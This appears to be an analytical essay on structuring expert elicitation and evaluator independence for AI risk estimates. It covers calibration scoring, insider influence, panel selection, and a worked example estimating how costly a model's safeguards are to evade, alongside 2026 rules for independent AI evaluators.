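| Evaluator expert | Questions the others and weighs all the data and arguments |
| Integrator | Turns the evaluation into a probability distribution |
| Peer reviewer | Follows the study from the start and checks both its procedure and its technical reasoning |

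In many large studies, one team both evaluates and integrates. It holds one workshop on the available data, a second where proponents of rival models argue in front of it, and a third where it presents preliminary results for criticism. Its distribution has to cover the full range of technically defensible interpretations, including ones its members dislike. The team then takes responsibility for the result, so nobody can say that a number simply came out of an average.

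The guidelines deal mainly with scientists' attachment to their own theories. They let one person switch between the roles of proponent and evaluator, as long as everyone knows which role the person is playing. That is reasonable for a professor who has published a model of ground motion, but it is too lenient for someone with a financial stake in the result, because she still has that stake when she acts as an evaluator.

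The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, has a stricter rule. Its working groups judge whether substances such as benzene or processed meat can cause cancer. Some of the people who know most about a substance have worked for its manufacturer. Under the 2019 preamble to its monographs, IARC can admit such a person as an "invited specialist" when a working group needs their knowledge. Invited specialists contribute to the discussions, but they may not chair a meeting, draft text about the cancer data or take part in the evaluation. IARC publishes their names and interests.

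The support for these arrangements comes more from experience than from experiments. American nuclear plants reassessed their earthquake hazard after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and several in the western states ran full SSHAC studies. But nobody seems to have run a controlled trial comparing separate roles with a panel of equals, and earthquakes strong enough to check the estimates are very rare.

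A witness can also influence the result without stating a number. In the German experiment on expert testimony, people working for opposite sides gave similar ratings but emphasised different evidence. An engineer who presents 40 red-team logs but forgets the five most worrying could lower every evaluator's estimate of the risk.

IARC's 2015 meeting on the weedkiller glyphosate led to a dispute over an invited specialist's influence. He worked part-time for an environmental group, and lawyers preparing lawsuits over glyphosate hired him as a consultant soon after IARC announced that the chemical probably causes cancer. He had taken no part in the final evaluation, but critics argued that he had influenced the people who did. Keeping specialists out of the final evaluation therefore works better when the evaluators hear from witnesses with opposite interests and can demand the raw data.

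### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

An analyst can test how well experts estimate instead of looking at their interests. In the classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts answer about ten or more test questions from their field before the real ones. These are questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, experts give a median and two other values, one that they think the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below and one that they think it has a 95% chance of falling below.

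These three values divide the possible answers into four bins. For a well-calibrated expert, the true answers should fall into the bins with probabilities $p=(0.05,\,0.45,\,0.45,\,0.05)$. If $s_i$ is the share of $N$ answers that actually falls into bin $i$, the calibration score is

$$C=P\!\left(\chi^2_3>2N\sum_{i=1}^{4}s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right).$$

That is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. If ten true answers fall into one expert's bins as 1, 4, 5 and 0, her score is 0.68. A colleague whose ranges are too narrow gets 3, 2, 2 and 3, and scores 0.002. The analyst multiplies each score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are. The analyst then averages the experts' distributions using these products as weights, giving no weight to anyone below a chosen cut-off.

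Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 professional studies. In each study, they weighted experts by their performance on most of the test questions and checked the weighted panel on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines calibration and informativeness. The gain came from narrower ranges, which made the weighted panels more informative, although they were somewhat less well calibrated.

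With safeguards, an expert may earn a good score on questions where she had no reason to be biased. Suppose the engineer predicts how long red teamers took to jailbreak ten rival models. She knows the subject and has little at stake in most of the answers, so she may do very well. The method then gives her extra weight on her own company's safeguard, where her judgement is most likely to be biased.

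Test questions about her own product would be better. An outside tester could record the jailbreak times for ten kinds of request and keep them secret until the engineer had predicted them. If the true times all fell between her lowest value and her median, she would score about 0.001, even though her ranges contained every answer. The method can therefore detect a consistent lean if there are enough questions, but with only three, the same pattern would score 0.19, which could easily be chance.

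Even ten good questions would test her only on evasion cost. No one can write comparable questions about how many people will attempt a biological attack, and an expert with a conflict of interest has the most freedom when estimating that number.

### Estimates with and without the insiders

An analyst can also calculate the result with and without the affiliated experts. Lurie and colleagues did this with votes in a 2006 study of committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on medicines. At 73% of the 221 meetings they examined, at least one voting participant had disclosed a conflict. When they excluded the conflicted voters, the margin became less favourable to the drug at most of the meetings where they could make the comparison, but the majority decision never changed.

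That is reassuring about yes-or-no votes, where a few biased votes may not change the outcome. But when numerical estimates are averaged, every answer changes the result. In the example where ten people a year attempt an attack, an unprotected model adds 1.5 percentage points to each one's chance of success, or 0.15 successes a year in total. Eight outsiders estimate that 20% of this added risk remains with the safeguard in place, and two insiders estimate 5%.

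| Calculation | Share of added risk that remains | Extra successes per year | One every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders only | 20% | 0.03 | 33 years |
| All ten, equal weights | 17% | 0.0255 | 39 years |
| All ten, with 60% of the weight on the insiders because of good test scores | 11% | 0.0165 | 61 years |

If the company has promised to accept no more than one extra attack every 50 years, it can release the model only under the third calculation. A reader who saw just that row wouldn't know that the decision depended on two employees.

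The gap between the rows doesn't show who is right, since the insiders may know about a forthcoming fix that the outsiders haven't seen. If the panel has only one or two insiders, publishing both results also lets readers work out roughly what those insiders said, which could discourage an employee from giving an embarrassing answer.

If the outsiders revise their estimates after hearing the insiders' arguments in the discussion between rounds, the figure "without insiders" still reflects the insiders' influence. The analyst can therefore collect the outsiders' estimates before and after they hear from the company, and publish both. If the estimates shifted a lot, readers would know that inside information mattered and could ask what it was.

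### Who picks the panel

A developer that chooses its own panel can get a favourable number from people with no conflict of interest. Sincere experts differed a hundredfold on the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen, so a company could invite the ones whose published views it liked. Rules about shares and salaries would not prevent this, so an organiser outside the company has to choose the members, preferably from several bodies' nominations and by published criteria.

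The best evidence that the choice matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). The researchers also rechecked a sample of readings and later paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited then reduced their emissions.

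The experiment changed several things at once, so random assignment may explain only part of the effect. Rechecking a chimney reading is also much easier than rechecking an estimate of how many terrorists there will be. Still, auditors with the same training reported quite different readings under the two systems, which suggests that a panel of excellent people isn't enough if the developer chooses them.

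AI companies still mostly choose who evaluates them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims rest entirely on tests that companies produce themselves or buy from vendors they select. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. A plan in Tech Policy Press would use a pooled fund to pay for independent assessments. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but says that pooled or government money would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

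One view at the expert workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe was that an institution that maintains risk models should not both serve a developer and audit it. By that standard, a consultancy that helps a company build its risk model shouldn't also choose the panel that supplies the numbers.

An outside organiser has interests too. A campaign group could fill the panel with pessimists as easily as a company could fill it with optimists. Choosing panellists at random from a list of qualified people would help, but for some parameters the list may contain only four or five names.

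### One parameter, from the engineer's file to the published range

The effort needed to evade safeguards is a good test case because insiders know a lot about it and outsiders can check some of what they say. Suppose a panel has to estimate the extra time a novice needs per answered harmful request, averaged over the first six months after release. The figures below are invented.

An organiser with no tie to the developer writes the question and defines what counts as an answered request. Much can depend on what counts as a failure, as NASA's cracked turbine blades show. The engineer may suggest changes, since she might notice an ambiguity that others would miss, but the organiser records each suggestion and the reason for it.

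Five evaluators privately estimate the quantity from public evidence before they see anything from the developer. They are two red teamers who work elsewhere, a fraud specialist from a bank, an AI evaluator and a forecaster. None owns shares in the developer or has worked for it recently. Their median estimate is three quarters of a day per request.

The engineer now acts as a resource expert, supplying information but giving no estimate. She submits the complete red-team logs, including abandoned attempts, the records of bans, how long each past fix took and every known weakness that is still open. A manager signs a statement that the list of weaknesses is complete, so leaving one out would be a false statement and not just a matter of emphasis. The engineer also writes down the best reasons to think that the safeguard is weaker than it looks. In the lawsuit experiments, a similar exercise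 removed most of the gap between the two sides' predictions.

The company may also send a proponent, who argues that the true figure is a day and a half because engineers will close most loopholes quickly. An outside red teamer counters that a universal jailbreak will spread within weeks and leave novices with almost nothing to work out for themselves. The evaluators question both of them and the engineer, if possible without the company's lawyers in the room. They can ask to see any log in full, and the two red teamers repeat a few attacks of their choice.

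During the questioning, the engineer explains that the classifier often fails on very long conversations and that a fix is four months away. The evaluators then make their second private estimates, and the median falls to a quarter of a day. A peer reviewer who watched the whole process confirms that nobody from the company saw or commented on the estimates before they were final.

In the earlier example, a novice needed 80 answered requests, which took 40 days with an unprotected assistant. If each request takes $e$ extra days, the total is $40+80e$ days.

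| Published figure | Extra days per request, with range | Days for 80 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators, public evidence only | 0.75 (0.3 to 2) | 100 (64 to 200) |
| Evaluators, after the company's evidence | 0.25 (0.1 to 1) | 60 (48 to 120) |
| Company's proponent | 1.5 | 160 |

The middle row goes into the risk model. Without the engineer, the panel would have thought that the more patient novices, who give up after 100 days, could only just finish. In fact they have 40 days to spare. If she and the proponent had been ordinary panel members, their estimates might have raised the average again, even though her information had lowered it.

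The organiser publishes all three rows, the evaluators' reasons, and everyone's names and ties. The details of the weakness stay private until the company fixes it, because they would help attackers. Readers therefore can't check the most important evidence, so a government tester such as UK AISI could see the full file and state publicly whether it supports the change. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure of this kind for risk models.

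METR used a simpler version in its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss after the company's redactions. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Readers can't judge the missing evidence from such a table, but they can see how much of the conclusion depends on it.

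The full procedure is too expensive to use for every parameter. It makes sense for the two or three that determine whether the risk is above the limit and about which insiders have facts nobody else has. For the number of attempts, the company may have little to submit beyond records of suspicious accounts, and the terrorism researchers can work mostly without the company's input.

### What the rules for AI evaluators cover in late 2026

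Companies have traditionally kept this work in-house. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association, describes a process in which internal teams assess a model's capabilities and the measures that reduce its risks, and outsiders may add to their work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that even the best outside assessments lacked practices that are normal in older industries, such as auditors' extensive use of non-public information.

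Access has since improved at some companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's and would publish its results. It also says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Accenture's work will include testing safeguards, but admits that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

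Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who get a desk at a company and go to staff drinks find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". The evaluators in the evasion-cost example meet the engineer for only a day or two, which limits what they can learn from her but makes them less likely to take her side.

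The most detailed independence rules are in the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard. The forum published it, with a checklist, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. One condition is that the company whose system is being evaluated has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Evaluators must also disclose potential conflicts, and the checklist includes a question on whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

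Bak-Coleman objected on 3 December 2026 that this question misses someone who left the company last month, has just finished consulting for it or is waiting for an offer from it. Scientific journals usually look further back, and one he cites asks about the previous 48 months. He points to a METR report covering OpenAI whose AEF-1 checklist didn't mention that a researcher who worked on the report had recently moved from OpenAI to METR. He also argues that the standard can't deal with evaluators who soften a finding because they hope for access to the next model.

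He is right about past and future jobs, and the problem would be easy to fix. An evaluator could ask its staff about the past four years and about any current job talks. METR had disclosed that one of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, so that evaluator's "no" on the checklist reflects a narrow question more than an attempt to hide something. Future access is harder to fix, because no declaration removes an evaluator's dependence on a company that can end the relationship. That would take a law or a long contract that guarantees access whatever the evaluator finds.

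The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026, which has no legal force, asks for some of this. It asks companies to protect evaluators from retaliation, including through funding that continues after an unflattering report. It also asks them to give evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees and candid one-to-one conversations with staff. The letter says companies should have limited time to make redactions, and only for reasons such as security, privacy and intellectual property. It also says they should let evaluators report how their conclusions differ from those of company employees, which comes close to publishing results with and without insiders.

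The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI carries more weight, because signatories use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that signatories must ensure that qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop that the EU's AI Office held on what makes an evaluator qualified and independent. In Illinois, a new law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 2028, so the companies will choose their own auditors.

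These rules concern organisations that test or audit a company from outside, and none covers who may supply the numbers in a risk model. If METR or Accenture ran an elicitation, AEF-1's questions would apply to that organisation's staff on the project, but a virologist or terrorism researcher who answered the elicitation questionnaire would not obviously count as evaluation staff. The EU code does require signatories to estimate systemic risks, but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, it calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them.

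A developer could therefore have an evaluator measure how hard its safeguards are to evade, under every condition in the open letter, then ask five of its shareholders how many people attempt an attack each year. The shareholders' estimate affects the estimated risk as much as the evaluator's measurement, and none of the rules would require the developer to say where that estimate came from. AEF-1 could partly close this gap by extending its questions about employment and equity to anyone whose estimate is used in the calculation.
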